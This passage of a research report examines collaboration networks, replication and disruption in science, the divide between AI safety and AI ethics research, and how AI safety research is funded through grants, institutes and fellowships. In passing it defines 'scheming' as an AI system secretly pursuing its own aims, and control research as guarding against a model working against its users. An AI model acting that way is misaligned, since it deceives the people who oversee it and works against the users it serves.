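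This test is lenient, since 50.3 per cent of claims would be expected to pass by chance. Overall, 55.6 per cent passed. Some drugs affect a gene differently depending on the dose or cell type, so Danchev and colleagues focused on effects that were consistent across conditions.

Their main analysis covers 2,493 of these claims, each supported by more than one paper. By their measure, a community is centralised if a few authors contribute to many of the papers about a claim while most contribute to only one. The odds of replication for the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for the least centralised (margin of error 0.27 to 0.48). If a claim had a 75 per cent chance of replicating in the least centralised communities, it would have a 52 per cent chance in the most centralised.

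Claims were also more likely to replicate if the papers behind them had different authors, used different methods or cited different earlier work. These features tend to occur together. When Danchev and colleagues analysed them all at once, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the pattern, so the data can't show how much using different methods matters by itself.

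The pattern may arise partly because people rarely contradict themselves. Two papers on the same claim disagreed 11 per cent of the time if they had no authors in common, but only 1 per cent of the time if they shared at least one. Five papers from overlapping teams may therefore provide much less evidence than five from separate teams.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Independent laboratories may choose to follow up results that already look solid, leaving weaker claims to the people who first made them. Danchev and colleagues' figures suggest that something like this happens. The first paper was right about the direction 72 per cent of the time for claims that eventually gained strong support, compared with 60 per cent for claims that nobody followed up, and this difference existed before any other team had checked the claims.

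If centralisation does reduce reliability, a consortium could do harm by encouraging the same people to keep publishing together. The French clusters increased collaboration among their members and seem to have reduced it with outsiders. But Danchev and colleagues studied how concentrated authorship was, and a field can have many ties without a few people dominating it. They recommended decentralised collaboration, while acknowledging that repeated partnerships are more productive and that projects like the Human Genome Project need some central organisation.

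### Small teams and large ones

Evans also worked on a much larger study of whether small teams are more original. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used an index of how far a piece of work displaces what came before it. For a paper, the index is:

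disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4, which suggests that most later researchers no longer needed the older work. A paper that everyone cites alongside its references scores close to −1.

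Wu and colleagues found that small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. John Walsh, who studies innovation, told The Conversation that one possible reason is that small teams risk less money and fewer careers when they try something unlikely to work. Evans told UChicago News (*Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*) that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

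The index has a serious weakness. Papers now cite more references, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a given paper and one of that paper's references. This lowers the index for recent work. Teams also grew over the same period, so large teams could look less disruptive simply because more of their papers are recent. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Pammolli et al., 2025) found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that it turned positive for teams of eight or more.

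According to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025), that reanalysis also used a different database from the original, left out papers with extremely high numbers of citations or references, and counted citations for only five years, whereas Wu and colleagues counted them up to 2014. If unusual ideas take a decade to catch on, a five-year count would miss them.

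To find out which choices mattered, Leibel and Bornmann ran the analysis under every combination of assumptions they considered reasonable. They found that larger teams consistently scored lower, but the difference was so small that they questioned whether it mattered in practice.

This is weak support for Evans's advice to funders. Team size is also a poor measure of how connected a field is, since many small teams can read the same results and follow the same fashion. Jason Owen-Smith, who helped invent the index, told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas and small ones to take risks, which seems a safer conclusion.

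### What a funder would need to know

The right amount of connection depends partly on how hard the problem is. If a good experiment can quickly show which method is better, connecting everyone does little harm. It is riskier when competent laboratories keep getting conflicting results, when differences between methods are small compared with the noise, or when the solution probably combines several approaches. In those cases a funder could support rival approaches for a fixed period and then bring the groups together, as Derex and Boyd did, but the timing is hard to choose. In their experiment, two of the partly connected groups failed because visitors spread one path to every pair before anyone had got far enough along the other.

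A funder also has to compare the harm done by a wrong answer with the harm done by a late one. In the simulation with 100 researchers, the ring reduced the chance of error by 0.88 percentage points but took 1,957 more rounds. This would be worthwhile only if an error did at least as much harm as about 220,000 rounds of delay. In a small group, the ring prevents more errors and adds less delay, so it could be worthwhile there. A field that routinely retests abandoned ideas can accept a higher risk of error in exchange for speed, because its researchers are more likely to notice mistakes later.

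Finally, a funder needs to know how independent the groups' methods are. Suppose each of three groups has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Suppose instead that they share a dataset with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would mislead them all, and that each group's overall error rate is still 20 per cent. The chance that all three are wrong rises to about 10 per cent, and adding more groups that use the same dataset cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

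The shared tools and standards that make a field more efficient can also make its mistakes harder to detect. A funder can estimate this risk from publications with the overlap measure that Danchev and colleagues applied to authors, methods and references. The measure divides the number of items two papers share by the total number of distinct items across the two. For example, if two papers have five authors each and share two of them, their overlap is 2/8, or 25 per cent. If the groups in a proposed consortium already overlap heavily in their methods, the funder could pay at least one team to check the main results with different data and equipment.

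## How fragmented is AI safety research?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together or discuss each other's arguments. But the main measure of this divide, that 83 per cent of collaborations stay on one side of it, probably overstates it. There is less evidence about divisions within AI safety research. The field's most committed researchers seem to know each other well, but most of its recent growth has come from researchers outside that circle.

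### Where safety researchers work and publish

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, maps about 115 organisations, including research groups, funders, training programmes and policy institutes. Companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic study the models they build. Universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR work independently of both, and governments have set up bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

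Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a magazine article based on interviews with researchers, attributes this spread to what each type of institution can offer. Companies have the most computing power and can access their own models. Universities offer more intellectual freedom but can't afford to train leading models. The non-profits try to combine that freedom with a company's speed.

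Safety researchers publish at machine learning conferences, in preprints, in company reports, and on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual venues, including that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

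Companies do not publish some of their research. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications in papers, and said this affected which projects people took on. Any study of publications will therefore miss part of the field, and will probably miss more of the work done at companies than at universities.

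### What counts as safety research?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last conference of 2026. It identified 2,328 safety papers, whose share of the total rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), training models to behave as intended, or finding and resisting attacks on models. Only nine were about control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is working against its users.

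The post also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations and funders. It found them in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 (16 per cent) from 2026. Most of the new papers therefore come from people without a visible connection to the dedicated safety groups. This could mean that safety has become an ordinary part of machine learning, or that two sets of researchers now work on the same problems separately. Analysing who cites whom, which the post lists as future work, would help to distinguish these explanations.

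A broader definition gives a much larger field. *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies, counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024. These are 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 safety papers at the three conferences in the same years. The difference is partly because ETO covers all English-language research, but its definition must also be looser, since the car parts maker Bosch is among its ten most prolific companies. Carnegie Mellon University contributed to more articles than any other organisation, but its 646 articles were only about 1 per cent of the total.

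In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and also found that the field is broad. The most common concern was errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and many papers continued ordinary safety engineering work. They argued that presenting AI safety as mainly about human extinction drives away people who work on it for other reasons. But their search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness. They also left out the forums, where discussion of extinction is more common, and stopped their search in November 2023.

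*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the safety community itself and gives a very different picture. It describes overlapping groups that have merged into one community. Members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from the study of risks to humanity's survival. They form their views through forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, where Ahmed presented the work, they are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

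These accounts are compatible. Members of a close community can share forums, beliefs and friends while working at dozens of institutions, and thousands of other people can study similar problems without belonging to it. A funder that counted only institutions would overestimate how fragmented the community is, while a funder that talked only to its members might not notice how many researchers are outside it.

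### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords matched 11,831 papers. Many of these were false matches, so they used a language model to check each title and abstract and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

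They classed a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They classified each author the same way, by adding up the matches from all of that author's papers. The co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

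Homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group, was 83.1 per cent. Yet only 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and only 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure can exceed both because a tie between the groups counts in each group's total but only once in the overall total. For every 100 ties between the groups, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

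safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%

ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%

overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

With these numbers, we would expect homophily of about 51 per cent by chance. The observed figure is about two-thirds of the way from there to complete separation.

The calculation works only if every author it includes belongs to one of two groups, but Roytburg and Miller class 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors as mixed and don't explain how they handled them. They can't have excluded them all, because no ties between the groups would remain. Under their definitions, a joint paper's keywords count for both authors, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written one together. The ties must therefore involve mixed authors whom they assigned to one side, perhaps according to which keywords were more common.

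This way of labelling authors also inflates homophily, because a paper that two people write together counts towards both their labels. Suppose every author has written three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and is labelled by the topic of the majority. Two authors wrote one of their papers together, and the topics of their other papers are independent. Each has a 3/4 chance of getting the shared paper's label, so the chance that they have the same label is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 per cent. Homophily would be well above 50 per cent even if nobody preferred partners from their own side. The random networks that Roytburg and Miller used for comparison don't correct for this, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the shared papers.

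Their second network avoids the problem by treating papers as the points and joining any two that share an author. The chance level of homophily implied by their figures is about 52 per cent, and the observed level was 71.2 per cent, only 40 per cent of the way from there to complete separation. They suggest that papers look more integrated than people because a few authors link the two literatures, but the labelling could explain part of the difference.

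However, the figure of 51 per cent mixed authors exaggerates how many people work in both fields. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "misinformation" and "transparency", so an author could count as mixed because of one such word in one abstract. Authors do still specialise to some extent. If each author's papers were a random sample of the whole collection, 59 per cent of authors with two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers.

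### Does the connection depend on a few people?

The abstract of the study also states that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the underlying results are for authors rather than papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most ties, about 230 people, lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups.

The figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Connections between almost any two groups of these authors would therefore depend on the same few people, because some researchers co-author far more papers than others. The top 1 per cent carried 58.0 per cent of the paths, compared with 52.9 per cent after shuffling, so connections between the two fields do depend somewhat more on the very best-connected authors. Losing them would also damage connections within each field.

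The distances between authors are more revealing.

| Pairs of authors connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Safety and ethics researchers are further apart than chance would predict. If their labels were shuffled at random, 21.5 per cent of safety–ethics pairs would be within five steps of each other, more than the actual share. But at five steps or more, ethics researchers were less likely to be connected to each other than to safety researchers, so part of the distance between the fields is because ethics research is itself scattered.

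The choice of conferences could bias these results in either direction. The data include nearly all the papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, 1,349 in total, while safety research has no dedicated conference of similar size. The data omit people who publish only on safety forums, who probably collaborate with ethics researchers even less than others do. The data also omit scholars who write about AI ethics in journals, and the 2025 papers from two of the largest machine learning conferences.

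### Do they discuss each other's work?

Researchers can learn from people they never write with, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what papers discuss. It covers 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, this time including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

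Of all the papers, 95.4 per cent scored low on both measures and were counted as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them (38 of these were safety papers), and 32 attacked the other field's approach (26 of these were ethics papers).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tension between the fields, but their scores can't show intent. Someone who studies how a model handles noisy images has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Their study also didn't cover any other pair of neighbouring fields, so we can't tell whether 95 per cent is unusually high. A more informative result is that 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never mentioned the other field, even in passing.

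The scores are somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figures aren't an independent check on the scores.

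The two fields connect mainly over human values. About 31 per cent of the papers that tried to connect them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of papers that did not engage with the other field. None of the connecting papers dealt with robustness to attack, a subject of 20 per cent of the papers that did not engage. Both fields also study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to prevent misuse, but they rarely work together on these technical subjects.

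### Divisions within safety research

Most evidence on the gap between companies and universities comes from AI research in general. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that AI preprints typically had both academic and industry authors 33% to 47% as often as they would if authors mixed at random, and that larger teams had not closed the gap.

Random mixing is a demanding standard, because people tend to write with colleagues at their own institution. If a fifth of authors worked in industry, 59 per cent of random teams of four would include authors from both inside and outside industry. A ratio of 0.4 would then mean that 24 per cent of papers had both, which is still a lot of collaboration.

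*What holds AI safety together*, a post by social science doctoral students, mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that the leading companies were surprisingly insular, while universities held the most central positions. A small group of people with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and companies, connected the rest. A commenter on the post objected that the students had in effect chosen papers that the safety community already considered important. Such papers probably feature well-connected people more than a random sample would.

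There is also friction between specialisms. Interpretability is the largest subject among the conference safety papers. Researchers in natural language processing have long studied how language models work, and according to Transformer, some of them complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and "reinvent" existing methods. A shared conference or a joint review of past work might reduce such duplication.

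In other areas, researchers may be too closely connected. According to a paper quoted in Transformer, research on "scheming" (when an AI system secretly pursues its own aims) was at risk of groupthink because a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community had written most of the studies. In biomedical research, Danchev and colleagues found that claims from such communities replicated less often.

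Even a close community can disagree about strategy. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each view is, but they suggest that safety researchers don't share a single position for ethics researchers to accept or reject.

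### Should safety and ethics research merge?

Relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities have sometimes been hostile. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the two "despise each other" (quoted in an earlier version of Häggström, 2026). In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) argues that the hostility is mostly due to misunderstandings, especially the idea that the two communities compete for a fixed amount of attention and money. He thinks they would do better to join forces against people who want to speed up AI development.

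Roytburg and Miller also want more joint work. They propose benchmarks that test whether a model both resists attacks and treats groups fairly, and studies that combine the two fields' methods, such as using interpretability tools to help audit systems for bias. They also suggest conference tracks and doctoral events that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This requirement would raise the number of joint papers, but the experience of EU networks suggests that many of the partnerships would end when the requirement did.

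The opposing view is that the two sides understand each other well enough and disagree about what matters. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced AI systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of its strongest critics were researchers who also worked to reduce AI's harms to society. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Some safety researchers find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system.

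If the critics are right, a merged programme would have to divide one budget between present harms and possible catastrophes, and whoever controlled the budget would set priorities for everyone without settling the dispute. The Human Brain Project split its field in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working together on shared problems, but they too warn that efforts to connect the fields could turn real differences into "false consensus". They add that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken.

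Part of the disagreement is about facts. A 2022 ethics paper argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, an objection that has weakened as systems have become more capable. But no experiment can show how to weigh a harm that is happening now against a much larger one that may never happen. Bristow and colleagues argue that people's views on AI are too varied to fit into two camps. A simple merger therefore looks less useful, because the same disputes would continue inside the combined field.

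Researchers don't have to settle these questions before they share data or run a study together. A good subject for a joint study is how safeguards interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than to make it either one alone. A team that tests only for its own field's concerns could easily miss such conflicts. Deciding jointly what to study is much harder to justify, because that is what the two communities disagree about most.

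## How is AI safety research funded and brought together today?

Outside the AI companies, most funding for AI safety research goes to separate projects and a few fast-growing organisations. Funders rarely pay a consortium to integrate the field, though some prefer applicants who work together. Philanthropic giving will probably roughly triple between 2025 and 2026. No funder seems to have compared the people it supported with similar people it turned down to see whether its grants changed who works with whom.

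### Who pays, and how much

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and estimates their giving in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
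| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Five smaller funders | about $19M | at least $30M |
| Total | about $550M | about $1,800M |

The total for 2026 is probably too high. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, funds more than safety research. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that its programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of the models. If these four areas received equal shares, the total would fall to about $1.6 billion. The figure for Longview doubles the growth of the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give through each other.

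Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grants reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025, more than double the $168 million of 2024. The same post gives an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these commitments cover two or three years, so researchers will not spend all the money in 2026.

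On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70 per cent of philanthropic funding in 2025 and will provide about 60 per cent in 2026. If it changes its view of which research matters, much of the field outside the companies may have to follow, even if researchers disagree. The long dominance of one hypothesis in Alzheimer's research shows the danger of relying on a single large funder.

Nobody knows precisely how much AI safety research takes place inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) confirms that the company does its safety research in-house because the research has commercial value as well as public benefits. That commercial value also makes the spending hard to measure. Training a model to do what its users intend makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same work as safety research or product development.

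Estimates of the number of researchers are also rough. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety at dedicated organisations and company teams, around 600 of them on technical research. The number has probably grown a lot since then. His estimate also leaves out most of the academics who write an occasional safety paper, though they now seem to account for much of the published work.

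### Open calls for separate projects

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 per cent of the applications. The fund totals £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

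Some of the winners come from other fields, as the institute wanted. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether a training method with more predictable outcomes can steer a model towards safer behaviour. Silverstein had already helped to develop the method, and the safety question is the new part of the project. The group's later papers will show whether it has changed direction for good or only found a new use for old work.

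Applicants to the Alignment Project did not have to form a consortium. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, everyone on the shortlist had four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped them improve their proposal. The institute's alignment team also offers support during the projects. This connects each project to the institute but not necessarily to any other project, although 60 projects could form 1,770 pairs. The alignment team is therefore a broker, and the projects could lose touch if its members left.

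UK AISI had said that applications for a second round of its Alignment Project fund would open in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now describes the fund as closed and another programme like it in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Staff departures may be part of the reason. Resolution, a new research organisation, lists among its founders AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two members of the alignment team, which had run the fund.

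The first round would be fairly easy to evaluate. The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get a grant are a natural comparison group. They also worked with a sponsor, so any later difference would come from the grant and not from that early help. But the groups are small. If 30 per cent of the unsuccessful applicants were still publishing on alignment five years later, about 48 per cent of the winners would have to be doing so for the gap to be statistically significant.

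Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, does more to encourage joint work. Its 2026 call offered grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to over $5 million, for one to three years, and favored collaborations among several laboratories. It is considering grouping some projects, particularly those on how people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, and expects to pay for shared computing and meetings. For the larger grants, it gives priority to projects that are a main focus of the lead researchers' work. Such a rule might have helped the Networks of Excellence, where the leading scientists named in applications often took little part.

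A preference for joint proposals also tempts applicants to add partners they don't need. Schmidt Sciences could check for this by asking which laboratories had worked together before and following up on the new pairs. Its 2025 round would provide only a small sample, with 27 grants worth $10 million in total.

Funders also pool their money. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a 2026 call for proposals, worth about $10 million, on what can go wrong when large numbers of AI agents interact. Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran it together. A joint call lets applicants write one proposal instead of five, but it also leaves a group with an unpopular idea only one chance at funding.

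### A few large organisations

Coefficient Giving also has open calls, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that most of Coefficient Giving's grants come from its own research rather than from applications. It increasingly gives large grants to a few organisations. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three total almost $300 million.

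Resolution combines researchers from AISI's alignment team with Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of mathematical statistics to alignment. The two groups now share an employer, a budget and a research plan, which integrates them more completely than a consortium could. Resolution's founders argue in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that alignment research needs enough good people in close contact, and enough computing power, to keep up with AI companies. They think universities and small non-profits work too slowly.

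This may not integrate the rest of the field. The grant includes $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, and none of it appears to depend on collaboration with other groups. Resolution will give a small part of its money to outside research and to services that the whole community uses. But every researcher it hires leaves another group, as AISI has already found. A merger also puts two research programmes under one management, which could drop one of them. The founders seem aware of this risk, since they say they want a range of research areas that interact.

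These decisions are quick. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first talking to him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving moves quickly because it thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, in which case a slow and careful grant could arrive too late. But speed makes it less likely that anyone will record who was already working with whom, and without that record nobody can later tell what the grant changed.

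Smaller funders usually judge themselves by their best grants. Manifund is a platform on which individuals choose where to send a donor's money. Its *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant that helped start Timaeus in August 2023, and presents Timaeus's later merger into Resolution as a success. Manifund argues that a few such successes can prove the value of the programme. This reasoning suits an investment fund better than a research funder, because one large gain can pay for many losses, while a research grant brings no such return. Timaeus might also have found the money elsewhere. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, and a few of that many would probably go to future successes even if it chose at random among reasonable applicants.

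### A programme with one director

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious and risky research, and lets a programme director decide what a set of teams will work on. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The budget is £59 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

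Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, describes tools that AI systems could use to write software along with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, a statement of what the software should do. People would still have to check the specification, but not read all the code. Some teams work out how to describe complicated systems, such as a power grid, mathematically. Others build the database that stores the descriptions and proofs, or design ways for people to inspect them. Another group tries out the tools on practical problems, starting with cybersecurity.

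The teams therefore need each other's results, unlike the partners in most research networks. If the theory team changes its mathematical language, the database has to change as well. This integration is strong while it lasts, though the programme's design imposes it on the teams.

The director can also change the plan quickly. The programme originally included £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, for training specialised AI models to use the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director, recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably not fund any of the teams applying, because commercial models were improving so fast. One of them suggested stopping the competition at once, although applications were about to close. The chief executive agreed when they called him, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

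ARIA could do this, unlike the Networks of Excellence, because it had not yet given out the money. The change looks sensible, since commercial models have continued to improve. But the teams that had prepared applications presumably wasted their effort, and a director with a worse forecast could have redirected the programme just as easily. Henry Markram and his colleagues had similar power in the Human Brain Project and caused a revolt. Safeguarded AI has probably avoided a revolt partly because it does not claim to represent its whole field.

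It is too early to know what will last. ARIA makes the tools open source by default, and Ammann expects their most important uses to come after the programme ends. She lists as an open question who will maintain the tools, write the documentation and set the standards after that. ARIA has raised this question about a year and a half before the programme's funding ends, earlier than many Networks of Excellence, which came to it too late to answer it. If researchers who never had an ARIA grant are using the tools in 2030, that will be better evidence of integration than joint papers among the funded teams.

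The page for ARIA's current call, *Safeguarded AI*, also points applicants to an online platform where they can look for partners with other skills. ARIA could use the platform's records to see whether people who met there kept working together, including those who did not win funding.

### Networks and hubs

The recent network most similar to the Networks of Excellence is TAILOR, an EU-funded network of European AI laboratories that started in 2020. It studied trustworthy AI, particularly how to combine systems that learn from data with systems that reason by explicit rules. It received about €12 million for some 54 partners, or roughly €220,000 each. The average partner in an FP6 network received about €230,000, so the EU again spread its money thinly over many institutions.

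TAILOR used part of its grant for research visits and workshops, and opened these to people outside the network. Such visits may create new ties, as the Swiss mobility grants did, but they are usually much shorter than the stays those grants funded. The EU has funded several similar networks, including ELSA, which works on secure and safe AI. Many laboratories belong to more than one. An evaluator who found that TAILOR's partners still published together would therefore need to compare them with laboratories that belonged to the other networks but not to TAILOR.

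The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which also began in 2020, cost about £33 million. It had a hub run by three universities and a set of "nodes", each working on a different problem, such as security, verification or public trust. Dividing the subject this way reduces duplication, but it can leave each node with little reason to talk to the others. Several of the programme's leaders went on to run Responsible AI UK, a later publicly funded programme. As with HiPEAC, it is hard to tell whether the ties formed in the programme would have lasted without new public money.

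In Canada, CIFAR runs the research programme of the national AI safety institute and funds small interdisciplinary teams as well as individual projects. This programme is much newer than CIFAR's gravity programme, and there is even less evidence of its lasting effects.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* are physical hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer researchers grants, offices and computing power, with priority for people who will be there in person. The institute hopes to counter the concentration of talent and computing in a few places. The priority for in-person researchers partly works against this aim, since people who can't move to either city are less likely to get support. Shared offices avoid the problems of distance that Cummings and Kiesler found in collaborations across universities, but they may also lead people to form new ties within the building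 at the expense of ties outside it, as members of the French clusters seem to have done.

### Fellowships

Much of the field's recruitment happens through short fellowships. The best known is MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers for a few months. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a page on a machine-written reference site, reports that MATS takes more than 100 people a year and that 78 per cent of its alumni work in alignment. The site is not very reliable, since it puts Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending on AI safety at about $50 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving itself reports.

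Even an accurate count of alumni working in alignment would be weak evidence that the fellowship had changed anyone's career, because people who apply to an alignment programme already want to work in the field. If 78 per cent of alumni found jobs in alignment, but so did 65 per cent of the applicants who narrowly missed a place, the programme would have added 13 people to the field for every 100 it trained. People who have left the field are also less likely to answer a survey. If 70 per cent of alumni replied and 78 per cent of those worked in alignment, the true share could be anywhere from 55 to 85 per cent. Satisfaction surveys are even weaker evidence, since the Networks of Excellence also scored well on them.

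Where fellows go matters more for integration than how many stay in the field. A trainee who works with a mentor at a non-profit and then joins a university creates a tie between the two, but one hired by the mentor's own organisation does not. The wiki also reports that over 40 per cent of the fellows in Anthropic's programme got full-time jobs. If many of those jobs were at Anthropic, the programme may be doing more to recruit for the company than to connect it to other organisations.

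OpenAI began a similar scheme in September 2026. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), it pays outside researchers for six months and gives them access to OpenAI's models and technical support. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credit on its service for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Both programs help outsiders do work they could not otherwise afford. But a researcher whose experiments depend on one company's models or software may find it hard to continue when the access ends, and may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

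Fellowships would be the easiest of these designs to evaluate properly, because they have many applicants, repeat every year and rank people for a limited number of places. MATS or OpenAI could follow every applicant near the cutoff for five years, as Baruffaldi and colleagues did in Switzerland, and count their new co-authors from other organisations.

### Meetings and links between governments

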